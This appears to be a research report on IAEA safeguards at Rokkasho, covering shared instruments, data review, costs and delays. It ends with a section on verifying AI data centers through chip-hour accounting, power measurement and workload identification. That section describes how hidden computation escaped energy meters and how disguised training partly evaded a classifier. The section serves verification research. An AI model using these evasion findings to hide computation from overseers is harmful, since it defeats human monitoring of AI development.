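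The proposal is sensible if inspectors treat the extra data with caution. Suppose JNFL declares that a pump was off all night, but its own unauthenticated sensor shows that the pump ran for an hour. Inspectors should investigate, because JNFL would have had little reason to fake that reading. If the sensor shows that the pump stayed off, inspectors have learned much less, because JNFL could have altered the data to match its declaration. Unauthenticated data can therefore raise suspicion more easily than remove it. As inspectors get used to the extra data, they may gradually start treating its agreement with JNFL's declarations as proof.

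The IAEA's position in 2009 was closer to this proposal than the dispute suggests. Tolk, who also co-wrote the 2007 report, and Zendel say that the IAEA may use data from an operator's untrusted equipment to check for consistency. They add that it might rely on such data more heavily in some cases, if it could confirm by other means that they were genuine.

Later technology may make sharing easier. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device from Sandia National Laboratories that makes an authenticated copy of the data from an operator's instrument. Engineers install it as close to the sensor as possible, which leaves less cable where somebody could alter the signal. It was field-tested at Springfields, a British nuclear site. The device can't correct a false reading from the sensor itself.

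Finch and colleagues suggest starting where the data are unlikely to be sensitive. Their example is a plant that packs spent fuel for burial, where inspectors could use data from the operator's cranes to follow the weight and movement of each load.

### What the IAEA chose for J-MOX

JNFL plans to turn Rokkasho's powder into reactor fuel at J-MOX, a factory next to the reprocessing plant. The IAEA chose extensive sharing there too. According to *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, 2024), the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL will each own and maintain some of the safeguards equipment. The plans include more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras.

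The IAEA drafted the J-MOX approach in 2006, three years before Ehinger and Johnson published their recommendation, so it doesn't show that the agency weighed their advice and rejected it. But the agency had not changed its approach by 2024, when Chew and colleagues, of the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL, wrote that a plant this large and complex can't be safeguarded without shared resources.

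In early 2006 the three parties set up a joint technical committee, which includes the Nuclear Material Control Center. The committee must approve the requirements, designs, test plans and test results for shared equipment before work moves to the next stage. The parties are also standardizing components and software so that the systems fit together more easily. These steps should prevent many of the late changes that were so expensive at Rokkasho.

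Their work is still closely connected, though. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority developed some of the measuring systems, including one for finished fuel assemblies (Nagatani, 2014, *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System*). In January 2024, an expert who had worked on J-MOX at JNFL joined the IAEA's team, where he reviews technical documents and helps the two sides understand each other. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL*, say that this kind of close cooperation made agreement possible at Rokkasho. Such cooperation also makes outside testing more important, because people who have designed a system together may overlook the same weakness.

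Construction delays have added another problem. Work on J-MOX began in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and resumed on the main process building only in September 2022. With more delays, equipment could age and software could become outdated before the factory opens, and the IAEA might have to pay to upgrade or replace them. Cameras are less of a concern because the IAEA can use them at other sites and buy new ones later.

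The parties also still had to settle how to share one of the most important instruments, a system that measures the plutonium left in J-MOX's glove boxes. JNFL had hired Los Alamos National Laboratory to develop it. In 2024, the IAEA was still working out how to split the system's signals securely and authenticate the data, and had asked for American support to work on the problem with Los Alamos.

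## Turning the data into findings: software, inspectors and cost

Rokkasho's instruments produce hundreds of signals, and no single signal is enough to confirm that JNFL has declared its plutonium correctly. Inspectors have to compare the readings with one another, with JNFL's declarations and with laboratory results. The IAEA developed a computer system for this called the integrated inspector information system (I3S).

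In 2007, I3S was collecting about 2 gigabytes of data a day from more than 50 measuring systems and about 70 camera systems, according to Durst and colleagues. Storing the data was easy, since a year of it would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but interpreting it was much harder.

### From instrument to inspector

Inspectors at Karlsruhe carried their data back to headquarters on floppy disks, which had replaced bags of paper, while Rokkasho collects inspection data over a network. *Installation of inspection data collection system at RRP* (2004), from the NMCC, describes how signals travel from each building to the inspectors' room. A server there stores the data and automatically passes them to an evaluation station.

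Ehinger and Johnson draw on their experience with I3S to list what such a system should do. It should receive the operator's accounts, schedules and relevant operating information. It should compare all these data automatically as they arrive and flag discrepancies, changed schedules and faulty instruments. Inspectors should be able to go from a summary to the original readings. Ehinger and Johnson don't say how fully I3S met each requirement.

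### One canister, from declaration to finding

Suppose JNFL declares that canister 417 contains 27.2 kg of MOX powder, including 12.0 kg of plutonium, and will go to the store on Tuesday morning. Inspectors can compare the following records:

| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
| JNFL's declaration | The canister's number, weight, plutonium content and isotope mix, and the time of the move |
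| Scale | The canister gained 27.2 kg during filling, not counting the cans |
| Camera at the scale | The number 417, both before and after filling |
| Neutron and gamma detectors | About 12.0 kg of plutonium, with the declared isotope mix |
| Laboratory results | The same isotope mix in the solution that became the powder |
| Detectors and cameras along the route | A cart carrying plutonium toward the store on Tuesday morning |
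| Detectors and camera at the store | Plutonium arriving in a canister numbered 417 |
| State-of-health records | All these instruments were working |

The figures won't agree exactly. The neutron count might indicate 11.9 kg, for example, so inspectors need to know how large a difference measurement error can explain. If the figures agree within that margin, inspectors can accept the declaration and then rely on surveillance in the store.

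### When a detector stays silent

Now suppose all the records agree except one. A neutron detector in the corridor registered nothing when the canister should have passed. The detector may have failed, or JNFL may have used the other route to the store. The cart may also have carried a dummy with a copied number while the real canister went elsewhere.

An inspector could investigate as follows:

1. Check whether the silent detector was working at the time.
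2. Look at the other detectors and the cameras on both routes. If they show the canister on the other route, JNFL probably just changed its plan, and the inspector can ask why the declaration didn't mention it.
3. Check the neutron detectors at the store. If they responded when canister 417 arrived, it contained something that emits neutrons, so an empty dummy is ruled out.
4. If doubt remains, have JNFL bring the canister back to the scale and neutron counter, and compare the results with the original ones.

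If the corridor detector had lost power but the detectors on either side registered the canister, the inspector can record a fault and arrange a repair. If the corridor detector was working and the store's detectors also registered nothing, the inspector has a much more serious problem, even though the camera shows the right number.

The last step can resolve the question because the powder is still in one container. A batch of liquid would probably have mixed with other batches by then, so the inspector would have to rely on tank records and earlier samples.

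### State-of-health data

The first step depends on state-of-health data, which show whether an instrument is working. They can include, for example, whether it has power and whether its messages are reaching the central computer. Without them, inspectors can't distinguish a quiet corridor from a dead detector. (A power meter in an AI data center that read zero would raise the same question.)

The measurements can also help show whether a detector has failed. A working neutron detector rarely reads zero for long, because some neutrons reach it from cosmic rays and nearby plutonium. If it records only its usual background, it is probably working and nothing passed, but if the background disappears, it has probably failed.

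At Rokkasho, computers attached to the IAEA's own tank gauges check whether the gauges are working properly. They also store data temporarily before sending it on, so a brief network failure need not leave a gap in the data.

With this many instruments, at least one will usually be out of order. If 120 measuring and camera systems each worked 99 percent of the time and failed independently, all 120 would be working at once only about 30 percent of the time. Inspectors need to find out quickly which systems have failed and whether another instrument covers the gap.

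State-of-health data can miss some failures, though. During the blackout of January 2023, a camera could have had power and a good connection while recording only darkness. Software would have to check the picture as well as the camera to catch that. As a simpler precaution against a different kind of failure, the IAEA's 2019 design guide recommends that operators label the circuit breakers and other connections that supply IAEA equipment, so that maintenance staff don't switch it off by mistake.

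### Software that came too late

The project team chose its instruments before it started work on I3S, though Ehinger and Johnson don't explain why that work started so late. According to the NMCC's paper, the data collection server was installed in 2003 and the cables in 2004, about ten years after construction began.

This order made some sense, because programmers can't finish rules for comparing instruments until the instruments have been chosen. But the IAEA could have settled much earlier what JNFL's declarations should contain. If JNFL declares that four canisters moved on Tuesday, a person can match them to the records, but software needs each canister's number and the time it moved, in a format it can read. The late start therefore forced JNFL to make expensive changes to its declarations.

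JNFL, the Japanese authorities and the IAEA each needed a data system that could work with the other two systems but remain independent of them. Johnson and Ehinger say all three learned that designing these systems when the plant is almost built is costly and frustrating, and produces less than optimal results.

The IAEA and its partners have tried to apply this lesson at J-MOX, the fuel factory next door. Chew and colleagues conclude from Rokkasho that the parties must design one integrated system instead of separate components. The plan at J-MOX is to send data automatically to a central server, where software will evaluate them in near real time. J-MOX was still under construction in 2024, so no one had yet tested this plan in a working factory.

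### How much people still had to review

In June 2007, when inspectors still processed much of the tank data by hand, Durst and colleagues wrote that the cameras already produced more data than inspectors could review accurately, completely and on time.

If 70 cameras each take a picture every three minutes, they produce 33,600 pictures a day. An inspector who looked at each for one second would need more than nine hours without a break.

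For incoming spent fuel, Yokota and colleagues describe software that avoids this by letting an inspector review the radiation data, video and declarations together. Only about 11 arrivals a day were expected at the peak, so the inspector could concentrate on the pictures of those arrivals. In 2007, however, Durst and colleagues reported that the system's radiation measurements weren't working optimally.

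Automatic tank analysis was routine by the end of 2009, but people still reviewed camera images in 2023, when two Japanese inspectors misread the images from the blackout. There is no public figure for how much of the review at Rokkasho is now automatic.

### Why inspectors stayed at the plant

Even with the unattended systems, the IAEA was using continuous inspection at the plant in 2007, keeping inspectors on site at all times. Durst and colleagues list this among the problems at Rokkasho because it increased the IAEA's inspection costs.

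People still had to check uranium bottles, remeasure waste drums, investigate discrepancies and service instruments in person. Johnson and Ehinger warn that unattended systems that need a lot of maintenance can defeat their purpose, which is to reduce the number of inspectors on site. Inspectors also make short-notice checks to confirm the plant's operating status, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

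Beyond these tasks, Ehinger and Johnson call the observations of knowledgeable, well-trained inspectors in the plant the most valuable resource, ahead of all the measuring systems and expensive software. At the much smaller Karlsruhe plant, inspectors could learn their way around and recognize which activities were routine and which needed a closer look. They may also notice things that a detector's designers didn't expect to matter, such as an unfamiliar hose or an open door that is usually shut.

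This is the judgment of two experienced specialists, who don't say how many problems inspectors noticed that instruments missed. Being present isn't enough either, since Thorp's own staff overlooked signs of a leak for months. Inspectors have to know what normal operation looks like, which is hard to learn at a plant that has processed spent fuel only in tests. The Nuclear Material Control Center says Japan has supported on-site training for IAEA inspectors at Rokkasho since September 2023. In its fiscal 2025 report, the center says it is also using inspection experience from the earlier tests to prepare for the plant's completion.

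### A long way from Vienna

Ehinger and Johnson say that Rokkasho's remote location led to much heavier reliance on unattended systems. At a plant easier to reach from Vienna, the IAEA might have relied more on inspectors and less on expensive equipment.

Distance also makes the equipment harder to maintain. If a detector fails, a specialist may have to travel from Austria to northern Japan to repair it. Johnson and Ehinger therefore recommend detailed state-of-health data, so that technicians in Vienna can diagnose the fault and guide an inspector through the repair. Instruments should also have parts that click in and out, with spares at the plant.

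The IAEA's guide says designers should decide, for each sensor, whether to send raw data off site, only the results of an analysis, or only the sensor's state of health. Sending only state-of-health data could be a useful compromise at a secretive plant, because a technician can often diagnose a faulty detector without knowing how much plutonium it measured.

### What it all cost

Neither the IAEA nor Japan has published a total cost for Rokkasho's safeguards. The figures that are public cover different years, and many apply to the whole country:

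| Item | Public figure | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | About $20 billion | 2007 | The whole plant, not just safeguards |
| Safeguards equipment and software | No total | – | – |
| On-site laboratory | No building or running cost | – | The NMCC had 18 analysts there in 2010 |
| IAEA project team | About 35 people | Final stage, by 2006 | Rokkasho |
| NMCC budget | 3.1 billion yen | Fiscal 2018 | All of Japan |
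| NMCC budget | 4.1 billion yen | Fiscal 2026 | All of Japan |
| Japanese inspections | 2,075 person-days | 2024 | All of Japan |
| IAEA inspections at Rokkasho | No figure | – | – |

The total cost would be hard to calculate because so many organizations paid. Johnson estimates that the Japanese government paid about 60 percent of the shared cost and that the IAEA and JNFL paid the rest. Other countries developed and supplied some of the systems through their support programs for the IAEA. JNFL also had costs that may not appear in any safeguards budget, such as design changes, modified tests and disrupted schedules. Ehinger and Johnson think the operator should pay the largest share, which would be a change from Rokkasho if Johnson's estimate is right.

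Japan's own inspections cost little compared with the plant. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) had a fiscal 2018 budget of about $26 million for the entire country, or 0.13 percent of what Rokkasho was worth in 2007. An undated NMCC page lists 30 qualified inspectors, 40 chemical analysts in two laboratories and 15 people who process information.

The inspection figure comes from *我が国における令和6年（2024年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2025), an annual report by the regulator's secretariat, 原子力規制庁. NMCC inspectors worked 1,798 person-days in 2024, down from 1,925 the year before, and the regulator's staff worked 277. The next year's report, *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), lists only 114 person-days for the regulator's staff in 2024, apparently because it counts other visits separately, and 144 in 2025.

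At Tokai, the IAEA had one inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever the plant was operating. Doing the same at Rokkasho all year would take 1,095 person-days, well over half the total the NMCC's inspectors worked across Japan in 2024. If 30 inspectors did the NMCC's work that year, each spent an average of about 60 days on inspections. At that rate, the IAEA would need about 18 inspectors to keep one on duty at Rokkasho around the clock.

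According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan receives more IAEA inspection and other on-site verification than any other country. No public figure shows Rokkasho's share of that effort. The closest available is the Office of Technology Assessment's old forecast that the plant would need roughly 45 inspectors.

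## Active testing and decades of delay

Rokkasho has had inspectors, instruments and a laboratory for years, but the plant has not yet opened. JNFL began building it in April 1993 and expected to finish within about five years. The official target is now the end of March 2027, and the governor of Aomori has said JNFL will definitely miss it.

### From water to spent fuel

In July 1984, the electricity companies asked Aomori Prefecture to host the plant, and the prefecture accepted less than nine months later. Slides by Asaishi (2026) give a detailed chronology. Asaishi leads a group of plaintiffs suing to stop the plant, but the slides' dates for construction and licensing match JNFL's.

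Suzuki (2023), in *Rokkasho redux*, gives 1997 as the original completion target, while Asaishi gives October 1998. Both could be right, because construction started three years late and JNFL may have revised the target by then.

JNFL tested the plant in stages, each with a more realistic material than the last:

| Stage | Start | What inspectors could try out | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
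| Water | April 20, 2001 | Tank gauges and transfers between tanks | Liquids as dense as the real ones |
| Chemicals | November 1, 2002 | Gauges in acid and solvent | Nuclear material |
| Uranium | December 21, 2004 | Sampling, analysis and accounting | Plutonium and intense radiation |
| Spent fuel | March 2006 | The whole system together | Long operation at full capacity |

The pond received its first spent fuel in October 1998, so inspectors could use their detectors there on real assemblies more than seven years before JNFL sheared any.

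The last stage is called the active test. JNFL and Asaishi agree that it began in March 2006, but accounts differ on when it ended. Suzuki dates the tests with spent fuel to 2006–2008. In Asaishi's chronology, the main tests ended in October 2008, but work on turning the waste into glass continued until May 2013.

### What inspectors gained from real fuel

Some faults, such as the trapped air in the input accountancy tank, showed up without any spent fuel. But inspectors couldn't fully test their radiation detectors with water or fresh uranium. They could check a neutron detector with a small sealed source, but in the working plant the detector also picks up neutrons from neighboring equipment and neutrons that bounce off the concrete.

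The earlier glove box example shows why calibration with known amounts of plutonium matters. Inspectors calculated that the two boxes held 5 kg and 2 kg, assuming that each kilogram added 2 counts a second to the neighboring box's detector. If each kilogram actually added 3, the same readings would mean about 4.9 kg and 1.5 kg, and the inspectors would have credited JNFL with about half a kilogram of plutonium that wasn't there. They can find out how much each kilogram adds only by putting a known amount of plutonium in one box and reading both detectors.

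With real fuel, analysts could also measure ratios of plutonium to curium at Rokkasho for the first time. Computer models of a reactor can predict how much of each the fuel contains, but not exactly how the plant will divide them between product and waste.

Inspectors can use the division as evidence. Ehinger and Johnson say the operator should declare how much neptunium, americium and curium it expects in each waste stream, so that inspectors can sample for them. If neptunium that normally goes into the waste stopped appearing there, somebody might have changed the process to recover it. Inspectors need results from real fuel to know how much is normal in each stream.

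Inspectors also saw how the tanks behaved when operators ran the whole process, with interruptions and mistakes. The monitoring software needs records of this behavior for its reference patterns.

The safeguards' performance is much harder to judge. Ehinger and Johnson wrote their account after the main tests, but they don't give the plutonium balance or its uncertainty. They refer to the "anticipated success" of safeguards at Rokkasho, which is a fair description because the plant has not yet opened.

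### How much plutonium the tests produced

According to Asaishi's figures for April 2026, Rokkasho holds about 3.78 tonnes of plutonium and 366 tonnes of recovered uranium, a total of about 370 tonnes. JNFL must have processed at least that much spent fuel. That would take about half a year at full capacity, but the work was spread over more than two and a half years, so the plant ran on average at roughly a fifth of the rate it was built for.

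The plutonium is still at Rokkasho, presumably mostly as MOX powder in the product vault. Asaishi says it is enough for about 300 atomic bombs, counting only the 2.4 tonnes of isotopes that fission most easily. The IAEA counts significant quantities by the total weight of plutonium, which gives about 470.

The plant also holds 229 cubic meters of highly radioactive liquid waste. JNFL had much more trouble with this waste than with separating the plutonium.

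### The furnace that kept clogging

To turn the waste into glass, JNFL mixes it with glass-forming material, melts the mixture at 1,100 to 1,200°C, and pours it into steel canisters. Some metals in the waste, chemically similar to platinum, don't dissolve well in the glass. They sink to the bottom of the furnace and can block the outlet. The glass must be hot enough to flow properly but not so hot that it corrodes the furnace walls.

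Asaishi lists what went wrong:

- In November 2007 the metals built up on the furnace floor, and JNFL repeatedly stopped and restarted the tests into 2008.
- In July 2008 the outlet nozzle didn't get hot enough, and the glass stopped flowing into the canisters.
- In November 2008 staff tried stirring the glass with a rod, which bent at a right angle and got stuck. The next month, they found that about 6 kg of firebrick had broken off inside the furnace.
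- In January 2009 a pipe in the same building leaked 149 liters of the liquid waste.
- In February 2013 an object blocked a nozzle and stopped the work again.

Furnace problems halted the tests for about three and a half years in total, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

JNFL has made only 346 canisters of glass at Rokkasho, about 4 percent of what the store can hold, so inspectors have had limited practice with the instrument that measures the canisters. They must also track the plutonium in the remaining liquid, which stays under safeguards until JNFL turns it into glass.

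### The earthquake and the new safety rules

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan rewrote its safety standards. The new rules took effect in December 2013. JNFL applied in January 2014 for approval of its planned changes at Rokkasho, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the basic design six and a half years later, on July 29, 2020.

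One of the biggest changes raised the peak ground acceleration the plant must withstand in an earthquake from 375 to 700 gal, or about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. JNFL must show that buildings, tanks and pipes designed for 375 gal can survive 700 gal, or strengthen them.

The detailed design needed separate approval. JNFL submitted the first part in December 2020 and received approval two years later, according to JNFL's September 2024 status report. It submitted the second part on December 26, 2022, and the regulator was still reviewing it in September 2026.

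A JNFL presentation (2025) explains that the company had divided the large site into three zones and used an average ground model for each to calculate how the buildings would shake. Reviewing the ground model was a major reason for the slow progress, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The regulator was also concerned that the schedule was driving the project.

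JNFL's president, Naohiro Masuda, told Jiji Press that there had been a gap between what the company thought it had to explain and what the regulator wanted to know. JNFL then drew up an overall plan with about 700 items to explain. It finished going through them on June 8, 2026, about seven months later than promised.

### The twenty-seventh postponement

On August 29, 2024, JNFL moved the completion target from the first half of fiscal 2024 to "during fiscal year 2026," which ends on March 31, 2027. Masuda blamed the time the review was taking, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024). Most sources call this the 27th postponement. CNIC (2024) notes that the number depends on how one counts, but Asaishi reaches the same total by counting 22 before the 2020 approval and five after.

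JNFL still had the same target in the summer of 2026, although a 28th postponement looked very likely. Kyodo reported that an official from the government's energy agency told Aomori's governor on July 3 that completion might be late, and that the governor asked for a realistic new schedule. At a government meeting on August 6, JNFL offered no new date but promised to tell the prefecture and the village promptly if it had to revise the schedule, according to the minutes.

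According to the regulator's record of a September 7 review meeting, JNFL was still preparing the amended application for the second part of the design. Asaishi puts the application at 60,000 pages. JNFL had less than seven months left to submit it, get it approved, and then finish construction, inspections and emergency drills.

JNFL and its critics also disagree about what would count as completion. In 2020, the regulator's staff expected JNFL to demonstrate the glass furnace's processing capacity in the inspections before completion, according to Shimada (2026), from an Osaka group that opposes nuclear power stations. In December 2025, JNFL argued that this was no longer necessary because the relevant article had been removed from the technical standards. It planned to test the capacity after completion instead. By June 2026, the plan was to run the furnace with simulated waste and check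 for leaks during the inspection before completion, according to minutes from Japan's industry ministry (2026).

Reprocessing wouldn't start immediately after completion. Under JNFL's January 2026 plan, the plant would process its first 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). A later completion date would probably push this back.

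### Did safeguards cause any of the delay?

Jiji Press attributes the delays before 2011 mainly to equipment problems and the recent ones to the safety review. Asaishi largely agrees, but also attributes some of the early delays to long safety reviews. Neither mentions safeguards as a cause, and neither did Masuda in 2024. Counting from 1997, the plant was 14 years late when the earthquake struck, and it will open 16 years after the earthquake if JNFL meets its current target. Engineering trouble and safety rules therefore each account for very roughly half of the delay.

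Safeguards did take up some of JNFL's time. Its workers had to cut the sheaths out of the input tank, and it had to change the format of its declarations. But there is no public evidence that any of this moved the completion date.

The delays may also have hidden how late the safeguards were. Inspectors didn't have their data network and laboratory until 2004, and the laboratory opened one day before the uranium tests began. If JNFL had finished the plant in 1997, the IAEA would have had neither, unless it and Japan had worked much faster. The IAEA might then have had to choose between holding up a finished plant and letting it start with weaker safeguards.

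### What years of waiting do to a safeguards system

Electronics age even when the plant isn't processing fuel. The IAEA had already replaced the data collection equipment for its most important tank gauges by 2014, and JNFL couldn't get enough spare bulbs for the lamps that the inspectors' cameras needed. Equipment chosen around 2000 will be more than 25 years old when JNFL starts shearing fuel again, unless somebody replaces it first. (An AI data center would probably go through several generations of chips in that time.)

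JNFL's 2026 progress reports list safety inspections, construction work and drills, but no retest of the inspectors' instruments. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities are responsible for most of those instruments, so a retest may be planned without appearing in JNFL's reports. A retest would be important because a neutron detector calibrated in 2007 may have become less sensitive, and a replacement would need its own calibration with known plutonium.

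JNFL has a similar problem with its own equipment. For systems that are already running, it proposed relying on past inspection results, maintenance records and some new checks, according to its June 2026 progress report. In September the regulator told it to work out the details of these substitute inspections and to consider doing more real ones. Asaishi says that 37,680 of 39,661 inspection points, or 63 percent, are hard to reach. Those counts give 95 percent, so at least one of the figures is wrong, but most of the points are hard to reach at either percentage.

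The new safety rules also require changes in areas that IAEA inspectors have already checked. JNFL is adding protection against tornadoes, fires, flooding and severe accidents, and must connect new equipment to the existing plant. It also plans to disconnect a pipe that discharges liquid into the sea. Inspectors have to confirm that any new cable or pipe through a containment wall is what JNFL says it is, and update their drawings and laser scans.

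People also leave during the long wait, which adds to the IAEA's existing problem with staff turnover. An engineer who was 40 when the active test began will be 61 in 2027. Detailed records help, but a new inspector may struggle to understand why a colleague ignored an alarm in 2007. JNFL told the government in June 2026 that it was strengthening its own safeguards organization.

Even the nuclear material changes during the delay. Half of any curium-244 decays into plutonium-240 in about 18 years. In the earlier example, the liquid waste from a tonne of fuel contained 20 grams of plutonium and 25 grams of curium, a ratio of 0.8. If that waste dates from 2008, by 2026 it contains about 12.5 grams of curium and, ignoring the slower loss of plutonium, about 32 grams of plutonium. An inspector who counted the neutrons and applied the old ratio would calculate only 10 grams of plutonium. Inspectors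 can correct for this predictable error or take new samples, but they can't reuse the results of the active test unchanged.

The powder in the vault loses plutonium during storage because about 60 percent of any plutonium-241 turns into americium in 20 years. A canister that held 12.0 kg of plutonium in 2007, a tenth of it plutonium-241, would hold only about 11.3 kg by 2027, even if nobody had opened it. If the same share applied to all 3.78 tonnes, about 230 kg of plutonium would have decayed, or 29 significant quantities. At Tokai, 29 kg of the apparent shortfall came from decay that the accounts had ignored.

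Inspectors must guard the powder throughout this time, and probably for years to come, because someone could take plutonium for a weapon from an idle plant too. JNFL plans for the neighboring J-MOX factory to produce its first fuel, with 2 tonnes of plutonium, in fiscal 2030.

Asaishi estimates that JNFL spends 300 to 500 million yen a day maintaining the idle plant. If that is right, 8 to 14 days of maintenance cost as much as the Nuclear Material Control Center's entire budget for fiscal 2026. The extra maintenance during the delay is one reason for the plant's latest cost increase, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025).

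### What nobody has tested yet

The active test gave inspectors good evidence that many of the instruments could work with real fuel. But inspectors have never closed a yearly balance on 8 tonnes of plutonium at Rokkasho. They also don't know how many false alarms they would have to investigate in a normal year, whether they could review all the camera images on time, or how much powder would build up in the glove boxes after several years of production.

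A short test can make monitoring look harder or easier than it would be in routine operation. A new plant breaks down more often than an established one, so inspectors may have seen more unusual events during the test. But specialists were watching closely and JNFL processed relatively little fuel, which gave everyone more time to sort out discrepancies.

JNFL's current five-year plan wouldn't settle these questions soon. It calls for the plant to reach 400 tonnes of fuel a year, half its design capacity, in fiscal 2030, with 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. With the same 1 percent uncertainty, the yearly balance would detect a loss of about 105 kg with 95 percent probability, compared with 263 kg at full capacity. Inspectors would have an easier job than the one the system was built for, and the plan gives no date for reaching 800 tonnes.

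## What instruments could account for in an AI data center

Inspectors at Rokkasho track one material, plutonium. Inspectors at an AI data center would have to account for the accelerators, the computation run on them, and the data that enter and leave the site.

Accelerators are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them like the fuel assemblies in Rokkasho's storage pond. Because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this approach as technically feasible today. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but inspectors can't always tell from an owner's name where a chip is, let alone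 what it is being used for.

Computation is more like the plutonium in the tanks and pipes, so accounting for it is the closest match to Rokkasho's central problem. It flows continuously, and an operator can divide it among thousands of chips and mix several jobs together. But inspectors who can't find some of the plutonium may still be able to measure it later, because it exists somewhere, while a finished computation leaves no material to measure.

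The data crossing the boundary are like the canisters that pass the detectors on their way to Rokkasho's store. But a device on a network cable can record data exactly, and no detector can measure plutonium that precisely.

### A balance in chip-hours

A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. Inspectors could write a balance much like the one for plutonium:

Available chip-hours = declared use + verified idle time + unaccounted time

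Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this kind of check compute accounting. The aim is for declared uses to explain nearly all the computing a site could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and inspectors can't account for 1 percent of a year:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours) | 876 million |
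| Declared use that inspectors have verified | 720 million |
| Verified idle time | 147.24 million |
| Unaccounted time | 8.76 million |

If each accelerator does 4 × 10^14 operations (additions or multiplications) per second, the unaccounted time is enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. So inspectors could account for 99 percent of this site's accelerator time and still miss a training run above the EU threshold.

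The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Speed.** An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the example assumes 40 percent utilization. Baker and colleagues say utilization can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. At 90 percent, the total would be 2.8 × 10^25, and newer chips could do more.
- **Usable time.** The operator must be able to combine the missing hours into one training run. They could come from 1,000 accelerators running all year or from the whole site running for 3.65 days. The same number of hours scattered across the site a few seconds at a time would be much less useful.
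- **A complete count.** The balance covers only the accelerators that inspectors know about. It can't reveal a second, hidden data center.

The example also treats 1 percent as the actual gap. If 1 percent were instead the uncertainty of the balance, as in the MUF calculation for Rokkasho, the gap would have to reach 3.29 percent, or about 4 × 10^25 operations, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

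At this size, the data center is easier to monitor than Rokkasho. One percent of the data center's yearly computation is 1.3 times the EU threshold, while 1 percent of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium is 10 significant quantities. But a site with a million accelerators would be harder to monitor than Rokkasho, because 1 percent of its yearly computation would be about 13 times the threshold.

The EU threshold is also a less stable standard than 8 kg of plutonium. It triggers legal duties and doesn't mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the computation needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. If it does, a gap that is tolerable today might not be in a few years.

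### Working out the declared use

The left side of the balance, total accelerator-hours, is easier to measure than its counterpart at Rokkasho. Inspectors need only count the accelerators and multiply by the hours, with no input tank to calibrate. Most of the uncertainty is in the declared use.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how many chip-hours a declared job should take. The simplest is to calculate how many operations the job needs and assume the operator ran it efficiently. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s. At 50 percent utilization, it should take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If an honest operator achieved only 40 percent, the run would take 6.9 million, and inspectors would see 1.4 million unexplained chip-hours. They could avoid this false alarm by assuming 40 percent, but then an operator who secretly achieved 50 percent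 could use 1.4 million chip-hours for undeclared work.

If declared work fills 80 percent of the year at the example site and inspectors assume 42 percent utilization when the true figure is 40 percent, about 33 million chip-hours will appear to be missing. That is nearly four times the 1 percent gap in the table.

Another way is to estimate the computation from the electricity the chips use. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on the Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. Most of the variation came from the number format, meaning how precisely the chip represents each number.

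They then calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter might fail to rule out, even if inspectors knew that the declared work had run and in which format. The upper limit was 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a faster format. That figure combines several worst cases that may not be possible together. But in a test, the researchers ran hidden work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity, and the total energy used did not reveal it.

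Under much stricter conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. Among other things, inspectors would have to rerun the declared work on their own hardware and know the monitored chip's clock speed, which no method now ready for use can reliably determine. They would also have to assume that any hidden work resembled the kinds the researchers had measured. If 5.9 percent applied to the whole example site, the limit would be about 52 million chip-hours, six times the gap in the table. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a figure for a whole facility, and they took their readings from the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter.

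Like the curium measurements at Rokkasho, an estimate based on total electricity use is only as good as the ratio behind it.

### Recognizing a workload from its current

The remaining approach is to check whether an accelerator's electrical behavior matches its declared job. Inspectors would count an hour as explained if the current matched the declared job and they had verified that job separately.

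A chip's current can show what kind of work it is doing. In training, a chip repeatedly processes some data and then updates the model, and the update has a recognizable electrical pattern. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference (using a finished model) and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

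They also tested four ways of disguising training, checking the software on each disguise after it had learned from only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the update pattern raised that to at least 98 percent. A classifier like this may still miss a disguise that its designers didn't anticipate.

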